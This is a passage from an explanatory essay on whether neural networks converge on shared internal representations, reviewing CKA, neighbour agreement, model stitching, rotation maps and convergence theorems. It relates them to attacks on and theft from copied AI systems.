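In October 2026 Shi and colleagues argued that the correction itself can make a CKA trend disappear. The threshold mostly follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, and these need not be the layers that gave the best real score. If the widest-ranging layers in a family of models gain effective dimensions quickly as the models grow, the correction subtracts more and more from the larger models. Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families, as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models:

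| Family of language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. That seems right, though the LLaMA-1 reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out chance.

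The criticism doesn't restore the original evidence. Raw CKA scores do rise with effective dimension, so showing convergence in overall geometry requires a different test. The neighbour trend isn't entirely secure either, because a small change in data preparation can reverse it. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. With clipping, the trend for the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.84, but with simple rescaling alone it was −0.92.

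Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision and language models differ mainly in how they stretch distances. If all pairs of inputs had the same order from nearest to farthest in both models, some order-preserving stretch would turn one model's distances into the other's. Allowing for any such stretch explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the typical mismatch than a simple linear adjustment did, which indicates that the order of the pairs differs between the models.

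### Larger collections of pictures

Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the four researchers behind the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He pointed out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, including Efros, then tested whether the agreement holds in a larger collection.

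In one re-test, researchers kept the same 1,024 captioned pictures as starting points but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million others. When they compared the 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10), the agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they compared only the nearest neighbour (*k* = 1), it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

In a small collection, two models may match a picture to the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. A photograph of a car might have only one other vehicle to match with. Among millions of pictures, the models can make different but sensible matches. The vision model can match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one that names the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection, so that it always covered 1 per cent of the pictures,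 agreement held steady. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Poor captions don't explain the fall. The researchers had another AI model write descriptions of about 500 words for a million pictures, and the scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew. They also found that agreement between the models on the order of distances peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. The weaker directions weren't noise, since each model used them consistently.

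One of their tests is stronger evidence against the neighbour score than against the hypothesis. When they added several pictures for each caption, the neighbour score dropped to about a tenth of its starting value, while CKA hardly changed. The score fell because the vision model's nearest-neighbour lists now contained mostly pictures that shared a caption, and the language model's lists couldn't match them.

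Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection with a fixed *k* measures agreement at a finer scale, so the collapse at least partly reflects a change in what the score measures. Koepke and colleagues accept that the scale changes, but argue that full convergence must include agreement at the fine scale. The two groups mostly agree about the facts and differ over what should count as convergence. The fine scale may matter more for security, because an attacker who alters an input slightly moves it a short distance, often within the same broad category.

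### Newer and more capable models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still agree more with vision models. They fitted a trend line to 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used, then tested it on 36 newer ones. For two measures of predicting and completing text, the line still had some predictive value. For science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, it did worse than guessing the newer models' average. The newer models' agreement with vision models had levelled off.

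The captions may account for part of this. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model on several sets of captioned pictures. On the Wikipedia set, the correlation between a language model's agreement with the vision model and its general knowledge was 0.46. The correlation was 0.66 on a set with careful descriptions written by people, and 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Clean captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement also rose with scores on science questions (0.73) but not with arithmetic scores, which depend less on knowing what things look like.

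These results are compatible, because a trend can flatten among the strongest models and still leave a positive correlation across the whole range. Besides capability, training data and method also affect agreement, and they can matter more than a several-hundredfold difference in size. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a text model with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 for agreement with vision models, while a language model with 72 billion scored 0.154. The smaller model was trained on text that accompanied 940 million web images, using a method for which the researchers also prove a convergence theorem.

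Herbst and colleagues also reported that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and another system, both trained to match pictures with text. Even pairs of models from the same modality scored only about 0.5.

### Models that take the same kind of input

Koepke and colleagues' results for models of the same modality have received less attention than the collapse in agreement between vision and language models, but they matter more for copied minds. The researchers enlarged the collection in the same way and compared language models with each other and vision models with each other. With *k* = 1, the hardest version of the test, the score for two sizes of one language model stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size, and the score for two sizes of one vision model stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Agreement between models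 of the same modality never fell by more than half, while the vision and language pair's score fell to about a fiftieth of its starting value.

They then used a different measure on ImageNet photographs and detailed captions, ranking pairs of photographs from closest to farthest in each model and correlating the rankings. Within each category, such as a breed of dog, the rankings from six language models of several families correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Across all the photographs, the rankings correlated at about 0.95 for vision models from one family and about 0.82 for vision models from different families. The correlation between vision and language models across all the photographs was only 51 to 58 per cent of the level among vision models. These correlations aren't comparable with the shares of neighbours in the earlier tests.

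Shi and colleagues found a similar divide using between 256 and 16,384 pictures. Their fitted slopes imply the following typical changes in the neighbour score for every tenfold increase in the number of pictures, with *k* fixed:

| Models compared | Pairs | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Vision with language | 15 | Falls by about 73 per cent |
| Vision with vision | 10 | Falls by about 38 per cent |
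| One language model design, different random seeds | 4 | Falls by about 2 per cent |
| Chance agreement | – | Falls by 90 per cent |

The models that differed only in their random seeds are the closest match here to minds that share a design and data. They agreed almost as well on fine detail as on broad categories, but there were only four such pairs, and the models were small, with 410 million parameters each.

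The high scores don't prove that training made the models alike. Shuffling the pairs corrects for agreement due to chance, but not for agreement due to shared inputs and design, which was high even in Usama and Chang's untrained models. The two vision models from "different families" that scored 0.82 were also closely related, since they were DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. The low score between vision and language models is better evidence that networks discover one reality than the high score between two language models.

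The source of the similarity matters less for copied minds, because they would share their senses, design and training up to the moment of copying. The dispute therefore does not undermine the version of Premise 1 that the argument about copies needs. Even if vision and language models never converge, models that take the same kind of input agree closely, including at the fine scale where vision and language models differ.

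But nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary photographs and captions. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with models built to encode text, and found that they agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. Disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would be if each model estimated the word's meaning from a limited sample. A word a hundred times rarer would produce about ten times as much disagreement. Minds that agree about dogs and cars may have less in common on the strange inputs an attacker would search through.

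The scores also measure how models arrange inputs, while an attack has to change what a model does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides a little evidence about behavior. It compares the internal directions that most increase a model's tendency to produce a given word or label. These directions matched approximately between language and vision models after a rotation. The researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the activations for part of an image in a model that handles both pictures and text. The second model then named a different object in that part of the image. The match is less surprising because the second model had also learned from text. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which a thief with a stolen copy of a digital mind would have.

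The contrast between modalities suggests that an owner could make copies differ more by changing the kind of data they learn from than by changing the random seed or the amount of data. Copies that learned mainly through different senses might come to organise fine details differently. But the vision and language models in these studies had separate starting weights and separate data, whereas copies would start with every detail in common.

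## Joining networks and swapping their internal states

A high similarity score shows that two networks arrange inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't show that either could use the other's activations. Researchers can test that by feeding one network's activations into another and checking whether the second network still gives the right answer. This test is also more relevant to the question about attacks.

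The toy network from the first section shows why such a test needs a connector. For the input (3, 1), the original version's activations are (4, 2) and its output is 10. The rotated version computes the same function, but it multiplies its activations by 0.4 and 2.2 and adds the results, so if it receives (4, 2) it outputs 6. If a connector first rotates (4, 2) into (0.8, 4.4), the output is 10 again, and the same connector works for every other input.

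### Model stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method now known as model stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They wanted to know whether different image networks capture the same information. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Take two trained networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Cut both at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of one network, the sender, and the late layers of the other, the receiver.
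3. Put a small connector between them. It is usually a linear map, which gives each of the receiver's neurons a weighted sum of the sender's activations.
4. Train only the connector, using examples of the task.
5. Measure the hybrid's error on new examples and subtract the receiver's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids often came close to the accuracy of the original networks. When Lenc and Vedaldi cut the networks at an early layer, the hybrid could work even if the sender had learned a different task. For example, some early layers from a network that had learned to recognise places worked inside AlexNet, a network for recognising objects.

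In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used model stitching to test whether successful networks each have their own incompatible internal representations (the "snowflakes" view) or all learn roughly the same ones (the "Anna Karenina" view). The second name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike.

Their results favoured Anna Karenina. For networks that classified the small CIFAR-10 pictures and differed only in their random seeds, the stitching penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. It was at most about 5 points when they stitched ImageNet networks trained on labelled photographs to ones trained mostly without labels. The CKA scores for the same kinds of pairs were erratic, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9 for the ImageNet networks and falling to 0 for some pairs with different seeds.

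CKA can be low for reasons that don't affect a receiver. For example, adding 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer lowers the score, but a connector can ignore them. Stitching also depends on which network is the receiver, whereas CKA is the same in both directions. Bansal and colleagues found that early layers from a network with more training data, more neurons per layer or longer training could improve a weaker receiver.

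The connector has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by using an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they retrained all the receiver's late layers instead of a small connector, they could no longer tell a trained sender from a random one.

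### Connectors that find another route

Engineers can train a connector in two ways. Task matching adjusts it until the hybrid gives the right answers. Direct matching adjusts it until its output resembles the activations that the receiver would normally get from its own early layers. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both on three designs of image network, joining networks with different seeds. Hybrids made by task matching kept at least 80 per cent of the receiver's accuracy at every layer tested. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others.

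If a hybrid works only when its connector learns from the task, the connector may be giving the receiver something other than the representation it expects. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found stronger signs of this in *Model Stitching*. Earlier studies had mostly joined networks at matching depths, but they trained 16 small image networks, stitched all 256 ordered pairs and tried every combination of blocks. A late block in the sender could replace almost any earlier block in the receiver with little loss of accuracy, although they had expected each block to fit only one or two blocks at a similar depth in the other network.

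One explanation is that a late block still holds all the information the receiver needs. Another is that the connector produces unnatural activations that happen to trigger the right answer in the receiver. Hernandez and colleagues tested the second explanation by measuring how far the connector's output was from the receiver's normal activations. The output was usually further from them than that of a connector trained to imitate them, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than the researchers had predicted, so they left the question open.

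The toy network can show how a connector misleads. Suppose the test uses only inputs in which *a* is three times *b*, such as (3, 1) and (6, 2). The sender has one neuron, which records *b* and ignores *a*. A connector that turns *b* into the pair (4*b*, 2*b*) gives the output weights the same values as the original network's neurons would, so the hybrid correctly outputs 10 for (3, 1) and 20 for (6, 2). But for (1, 1) it outputs 10 instead of 4. Lowering *a* from 3 to 2.8, the attack that flipped the original network's answer, has no effect on the hybrid. Stitching can therefore get a perfect score even when the two networks respond to different features of the input and would be fooled by different attacks.

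Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, produced the same failure in trained networks. They joined a sender that had learned to classify plain patches of colour to a receiver that had learned to recognise grey handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy. The sender's pictures contained no digits, so it could not pass on any information about shape. The hybrid classified the colours with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer where they joined the networks.

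The researchers also tried senders with even less in common with the receiver. In one test, the sender had learned from ImageNet photographs and the receiver from pictures of the sound frequencies in birdsong. In another, they replaced the sender with random numbers grouped into clusters, one for each class. The table gives the hybrids' accuracy, in per cent, for four of the places where they made the join. Stylised pictures are photographs with misleading textures, which force a network to rely on shape.

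| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 4 | Before the final layer | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Stylised pictures into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the sender has sorted its inputs into well-separated clusters, so the connector only has to match each cluster to one of the receiver's answers. In another test, they joined a digit network to itself and trained the connector to turn every 0 into a 1, every 1 into a 2 and so on. The connector worked well at the later layers. They object to treating successful stitching as evidence that networks share a model of reality, since birdsong, photographs and random noise have no reality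 in common.

The objection is weaker for joins near the start of a network. When the researchers joined the birdsong networks before the first block, the hybrid scored 15.4 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent that guessing among ten classes would give. The colour experiment worked at every layer, but ten plain colours are so easy to sort that the clusters exist almost from the start.

### A stricter test

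Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reply that the problem comes from the usual way of training the connector, and that a stricter version of stitching can avoid it. For each training picture, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's early layers respond to it almost exactly as they do to the picture, though the two may look completely different. They then train the connector on these synthetic pictures, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and test the hybrid on ordinary pictures.

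If both networks respond to the same features, the receiver also responds to each synthetic picture as it does to the original, and the connector learns a useful map. But if the receiver depends on a feature that doesn't affect the sender, the synthetic pictures contain the wrong values of that feature. The receiver's responses to them then can't guide the connector, and the hybrid fails on real pictures. In the toy example, (1, 1) would work as a substitute for (3, 1) in the sender, because *b* is 1 in both, but the receiver outputs 4 for (1, 1) and 10 for (3, 1).

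The senders, in order of increasing difference from the receiver, were the receiver itself, a network trained from another seed, a network that had first learned without labels, and a network that had learned to rely on a coloured pixel added to each picture as a clue to its class. Under ordinary stitching, all of them scored as highly similar to the receiver at the later layers, including the one that relied on the pixel. Under the stricter test, that network's similarity quickly fell to chance, and the others' similarity declined in the expected order.

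This keeps stitching viable as a method but weakens the older evidence for convergence, because small penalties like those Bansal and colleagues found can overstate how much two networks share. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples were more alike than ordinary networks. If the same is true of digital minds, training every copy to resist attacks could make the copies more alike. They studied only image classifiers, though, and acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the test against.

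A simpler response is to return to direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity recommend in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing behaviour. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects geometry and behaviour theoretically, deriving an upper limit on the error after stitching from how well two networks' kernels align. Stitching should therefore work when the kernels align well, but the experiments by Smith and colleagues show that successful stitching does not imply that the kernels align.

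### Replacing the connector with a rotation

A connector that can only rotate activations has much less freedom to create a new route, because it can't discard a feature, magnify a weak one or merge two clusters. Researchers also don't need to train it on a task. They record both networks' activations for the same inputs and calculate the rotation that best aligns them, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

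In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Moschella and colleagues avoid even this calculation. They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by the cosine of the angle between its activations and each anchor's. If (1, 1) is an anchor in the toy network, the cosine for (3, 1) is 8 / (√20 × 2), or about 0.89, in both the original and the rotated versions. A network trained on these descriptions can therefore use another network's without a connector. The method depends on the choice of anchors, and works only if the two networks have similar angles between their activations.

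A rotation seems to work better than relative representations for carrying information between language models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) took simple classifiers trained to read one model's activations and applied them to another model, using a rotation calculated from 600 unlabelled passages. Across 30 pairs of models, the rotation scored 0.108 higher than a many-layer version of relative representations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But according to the study's subtitle, better alignment "does not mean better probe transfer", so even here a similarity score is a poor substitute for testing the transfer.

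Rotations can also reveal correspondences that a direct comparison misses. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models each trained on a single language. The researchers took a sentence's activations in one model and looked for its translation among the activations in another. The closest match was correct 0.2 per cent of the time without a map and 88.7 per cent after a single rotation. More flexible maps found fewer correct translations.

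*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for nine small language models that differed only in their seeds. The researchers built a dictionary of features for one model and used it to reconstruct another's activations. Without a rotation, the dictionary explained at most 75 per cent of the variation and sometimes did worse than always predicting the average activation. A rotation raised the share explained to between 85 and 99 per cent. Internal edits that pushed one model towards a behaviour had the opposite effect in another until the researchers applied the rotation.

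### Plato's Key

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether one language model can use another's representations. It studies factual recall, which works a little like looking something up in a table. When a language model reads "The capital of Germany is", its early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at the word "Germany". Later layers use that representation as a key to retrieve "Berlin" from the model's weights.

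The researchers took the key for "France" from a donor model, mapped it into the coordinates of a recipient model, and replaced the recipient's key for "Germany" with it. The transfer succeeded if the recipient then answered "Paris". The recipient had to retrieve the answer from its own weights, so the donor supplied only the question's subject.

The map is

ẑ_B = μ_B + *s* R(*z*_A − μ_A)

Here *z*_A is the donor's key, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, R is a rotation, and *s* is a single number that adjusts the scale. For example, suppose the donor's key is (5, 0) and its average key is (1, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (4, 0). If R is a quarter turn, rotating gives (0, 4), and if *s* is 0.5, scaling gives (0, 2). Adding the recipient's average key, say (3, 3), gives (3, 5), which goes into the recipient.

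To find R, the researchers put the centred keys for the training facts into two tables, Z_A for the donor and Z_B for the recipient, with one column per key. They factor the product Z_B Z_Aᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ stretches each axis by a different amount. Dropping the stretch leaves R = UVᵀ. Multiplying by the scale *s* = ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖ gives the donor's keys the same overall spread as the recipient's. If the two models' layers have different widths, R rotates only as many dimensions as the narrower layer has.

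The experiment covered 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, in 20 donor and recipient pairs. The researchers used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and book authors, and for each pair kept only those both models could recall. They fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects that did not appear in those facts.

Across the 20 pairs, the recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41 per cent of swaps, with a range of 34 to 46 per cent. When the researchers swapped in the recipient's own key for "France", the median was 55 per cent, so most of the failures come from the swap itself rather than the change of model. Control maps, including random rotations, succeeded at most 2.2 per cent of the time.

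Because the subjects in the test were new, the objection about matching clusters has less force here. A map that merely paired each training subject with an answer would have nothing to offer for a country it had never seen. More flexible maps also rarely did better, as the number of pairs in which each differed clearly from the rotation shows:

| Alternative map | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
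|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after evening out the spread in each direction | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Linear map | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |

Chaining two rotations, from model A to model B and then to model C, kept a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of a direct map from A to C, as one would expect if all three models shared one arrangement. A map that used only the 256 strongest directions of variation in each model kept 74 per cent. In another test, a donor's key recovered 18 per cent of the facts the recipient had stored but failed to recall on its own.

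Belonging to the same family seems to have made little difference. The median transfer accuracy was 43 per cent for the nine pairs of models from the same family and 40 per cent for the 11 pairs from different families. The best result came from an unrelated pair, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the models' training text probably overlapped, so they were less independent than their separate developers might suggest.

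### How much the result supports

Within two days, the AI researcher Andrew Trask responded with an essay called *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026). He argues that networks are converging on the same neurons and that AI companies are "spending billions of dollars to create copies of the ~same AI". He suggests that 99.99 per cent of training merely extracts what earlier models already contain.

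The experiment doesn't support claims that broad. It doesn't measure the share of training that repeats earlier work, and two models can match after a rotation without sharing a single neuron, like the original and rotated toy networks. All 12 models process text, while the hypothesis also covers vision and other kinds of data. The test covered only factual recall, a small part of what language models do, and excluded facts that either model didn't know. For each pair, the researchers chose the donor and recipient layers that gave the best results on a separate set of facts. That fairly tests whether transfer is possible, but it doesn't show that any layer would work.

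*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* also tested 19 image classifiers that, unlike the model trained on both images and text, had never learned from text. Adding a word's rotated direction to a classifier's activations made the classifier favour the matching object in all 437 pairs of models, and the method also worked in reverse. But the effect was only 20 to 23 per cent as large as that of the receiving model's own direction. About two-thirds of it was shared with closely related objects, so some of what transferred was "some kind of dog" rather than a particular breed.

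A smaller study had mixed results even among language models. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network to convert one model's activations for a whole question into another's. For three pairs of models, the converted activations were closest to those for the right question, out of 20 questions, 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

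He then inserted the converted activations into the second model while it was writing, and checked whether its text was closest to the original question. This worked for one of the three pairs, in 23.3 per cent of trials, compared with none when he inserted activations for the wrong question. It never worked for the two pairs in which Mistral-7B received the activations. Even in the successful trials the match was loose. For example, a question about the square of 9 led the second model to write about the area of a triangle.

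Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture. His evidence is thin, because he ran only 30 trials per pair and all three pairs used the same general design. The two failures had the same recipient, which also differed from the successful one in size and training. He inserted the activations at a fixed middle layer, whereas Cheng and colleagues searched for the best layers, and he used a trained neural network, which in their tests usually did no better than a rotation and often did worse. Keys from a Llama model worked in their own Mistral-7B recipient 34 per cent of the time. So his failures were probably due more to his method than to any basic incompatibility. Still, they show that an attempt to exploit a close match between two models' activations can fail, which is also a warning about premise 2.

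### Translating without matching examples

All the maps so far need activations from both networks for the same inputs. Jha and colleagues removed that requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Encoders, which are networks built for search and comparison, summarise a whole text as a list of numbers called an embedding. Different encoders give the same text completely different embeddings.

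The vec2vec system starts with two sets of embeddings, each from a different encoder, with no text in common. It learns to convert both sets into shared coordinates, and from there into either encoder's format, using only the overall shape of each set. If both encoders place texts at similar relative distances, it should be possible to align the two sets, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same coastline.

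In one test, the researchers translated embeddings into a second encoder's format and looked for the text whose real embedding was closest. It was the right text 99 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time with a third encoder. Comparing the untranslated embeddings almost never found the right text, and neither did optimal transport, a standard method for matching two clouds of points. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), translates with linear maps, which fits the evidence that networks often differ by little more than a rotation.

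This has consequences for privacy. Companies store embeddings of private documents in databases. A thief who stole only the embeddings, without the documents or the encoder, could translate them into the format of an encoder they own, then use that encoder to work out what the documents are about or infer details about the people in them. The thief would need enough embeddings to reveal how they are arranged relative to one another, and the documents would have to resemble texts the thief already has.

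An owner of copied minds might scramble each copy's internal coordinates, as in the rotated toy network, so that activations stolen from one copy would be useless in another. A thief who could show both copies the same few thousand inputs could probably calculate the rotation and undo it, and might not even need matching inputs. The scrambling also wouldn't prevent attacks that come in through the senses, because each copy would still respond to every input as before.

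## Why theory expects convergence, and under what conditions

The evidence so far comes from existing networks, most of which have similar designs and overlapping training data, so it can't settle whether copies of a mind would stay alike after histories nobody has tried. Theorists instead ask under what conditions training has only one possible outcome. If any of those conditions fails, copies could differ.

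### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that networks now learn many tasks at once. Each task rules out some ways of representing the inputs, so fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. Suppose a network computes *pa* + *qb* from the inputs (*a*, *b*), and training sets *p* and *q*. If it only has to output 10 for (3, 1), it can use *p* = 3 and *q* = 1, *p* = 2 and *q* = 4, or infinitely many other pairs. If it must also output 4 for (1, 1), only *p* = 3 and *q* = 1 work.

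The logic is sound, because adding a requirement cannot add solutions. But requirements about outputs restrict only what a network computes. The stretched toy network from the first section also computes 3*a* + *b*, so it would pass every further test of its outputs, even though (1, 1) has a different nearest neighbour there. A small set of solutions can also contain very different ones.

The second pressure is capacity. If one representation is best, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while small networks learn different approximations. This assumes that such a representation exists and that training finds it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that large networks can also fit the same data in more ways, so the argument from capacity depends on the third pressure, simplicity.

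Training tends to favour simple solutions, partly because engineers often penalise large weights and partly because networks seem to tend towards simple fits even without a penalty. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen as networks grow. What counts as simple depends on the network's design, since a function that is simple for one network to express may be complicated for another. That weakens the argument that unrelated networks converge, but not the argument that copies do, because copies share a design. The simplest solution may also be inaccurate, so networks can converge by all learning the same misleading shortcut.

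Shi and colleagues separated the effect of simplicity from the effect of data in a proof about linear autoencoders. These networks have no nonlinear steps, and they compress an input into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Many solutions work equally well, because the second half of the network can undo any reversible change in the first half. If training only follows the error downhill in infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine how the final representation stretches the distances between inputs, and no amount of data removes the difference between two runs. If training also penalizes large weights, which favors simpler solutions, all the best solutions have the same distances between inputs. In their experiments, however, ordinary networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions.

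Other details of training may also matter. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes work by Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang as the first rigorous proof of perfect convergence. The proof covers deep linear networks trained on random batches of examples, so it doesn't automatically extend to the nonlinear networks people use.

### From co-occurrence to one pattern of distances

Huh and colleagues also derive what networks might be converging towards. They imagine a world that produces a sequence of events, and a learner that observes them and has to recognise which observations occur close together in time. The argument has four steps:

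1. The learner sees pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments and the rest from moments chosen at random. It has to judge which kind each pair is.
2. For observations *x* and *y*, the best possible judgement depends on the ratio P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)). The top is the probability of seeing them together, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they were unrelated.
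3. The learner scores a pair by the inner product of its two representations, and training pushes the score towards the logarithm of the odds. At best, therefore, ⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩ = log [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))] + *c*, where *c* is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict.
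4. Suppose every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence. Two photographs then occur together exactly as often as their events do, and so do the two sentences. A learner that sees only photographs and a learner that reads only sentences end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant.

Here is an invented household with three events. The table counts 32 pairs of observations from nearby moments, with the PMI in brackets. The logarithms are base 2, which affects only the scale.

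| | Kettle boils | Someone pours tea | Dog goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle boils | 4 (1) | 3 (0.585) | 1 (−2) |
| Someone pours tea | 3 (0.585) | 4 (1) | 1 (−2) |
| Dog goes out | 1 (−2) | 1 (−2) | 14 (0.807) |

The kettle accounts for 8 of the 32 observations, or a quarter, and so does the tea. If they were unrelated, they would share a pair 1/16 of the time. They actually share one 3/32 of the time, which is 1.5 times as often, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.5 is 0.585.

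The squared distance between two representations is the sum of their inner products with themselves, minus twice their inner product with each other. The squared distance is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.585 = 0.83 between the kettle and the tea, and 1 + 0.807 + 4 = 5.81 between the kettle and the dog. No set of vectors has the inner products in the table, but adding 1 to every entry fixes this without changing any distance.

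The proof no longer applies when observations lose information. Suppose the sentences say "someone makes a drink" for both the kettle and the tea. The reader then has only two observations, with 14 pairs of drinks, 14 pairs of dog outings and 4 mixed pairs. The reader places drinks and dogs 5.61 apart, close to the other learner's 5.81, but the distance between the kettle and the tea drops from 0.83 to zero. The two learners agree on broad categories but disagree on details, much as Koepke and colleagues found for real vision and language models. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases, how closely networks can agree is limited by the information that the two kinds of observation share.

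Convergence also depends on the training goal. Shi and colleagues studied two learners that both learn from pairs but use different error formulas. In their model, with enough data, both learners rank pairs of inputs by distance in the same order, but the distances differ. A squared distance of *D* in one learner becomes 2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)) in the other, where *t* is a setting of the training goal. If *t* is 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73, so the second goes from four times the first to about twice.

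Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours by counting how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs. They then arranged the colours so that pairs with a high PMI were close together. The layout roughly matched how people perceive colours, and so did layouts from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. However, they judged the match by eye, and colour is an unusually easy case because both photographs and words convey it well.

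### The theorem for joint-embedding networks

The October 2026 paper *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* proves convergence for a type of network that engineers do train. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related inputs. One part of its training goal pulls the embeddings of each pair together, and another part stops it from giving every input the same embedding. The theorem has four conditions:

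1. The world has a finite number of states, and each photograph or sentence is enough to identify the state it describes.
2. The image network and the text network train on pairs that link the same states equally often.
3. Each network reaches the best possible score, as if it had unlimited data.
4. The best solution is unique, apart from rotations.

The two networks then represent every state identically up to one rotation, even if neither has ever seen the other's kind of data. In the proof, condition 1 lets us rewrite each network's training goal in terms of states instead of pixels or words. Condition 2 makes the rewritten goals identical, so both networks are solving the same problem. Condition 4 ensures that this problem has only one solution, up to rotation.

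Most of the difficulty lies in condition 4. The paper proves that this condition holds for JEPAs whose coordinates must be uncorrelated and equally spread out, provided there is a "spectral gap". To illustrate, suppose a world has four equally common states: a dog on a beach, a dog in a park, a bus on a street and a bus in a depot. In 90 per cent of training pairs, both states are dogs or both are buses, and each state is as likely to be paired with itself as with the other state of its kind. The other 10 per cent pair a dog with a bus.

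A good coordinate has similar values for both members of a pair. One that is 1 for dogs and −1 for buses has a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 between the two members. A coordinate that separates the two dogs and ignores the buses has a correlation of 0, as does one that separates the two buses and ignores the dogs. A network with one coordinate must therefore use it to separate dogs from buses. A network with two can use the second to separate the dogs, the buses or some mixture, all equally well. The spectral gap is the correlation of the last coordinate the network has room for, minus that of the next best coordinate. The gap is 0.8 for networks with one coordinate and 0 for networks with two, so two networks of the second kind may end up different.

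Real networks won't train on perfectly matched pairs, so the paper also limits how far apart they can end up:

distance after the best rotation ≤ (2√2 / δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

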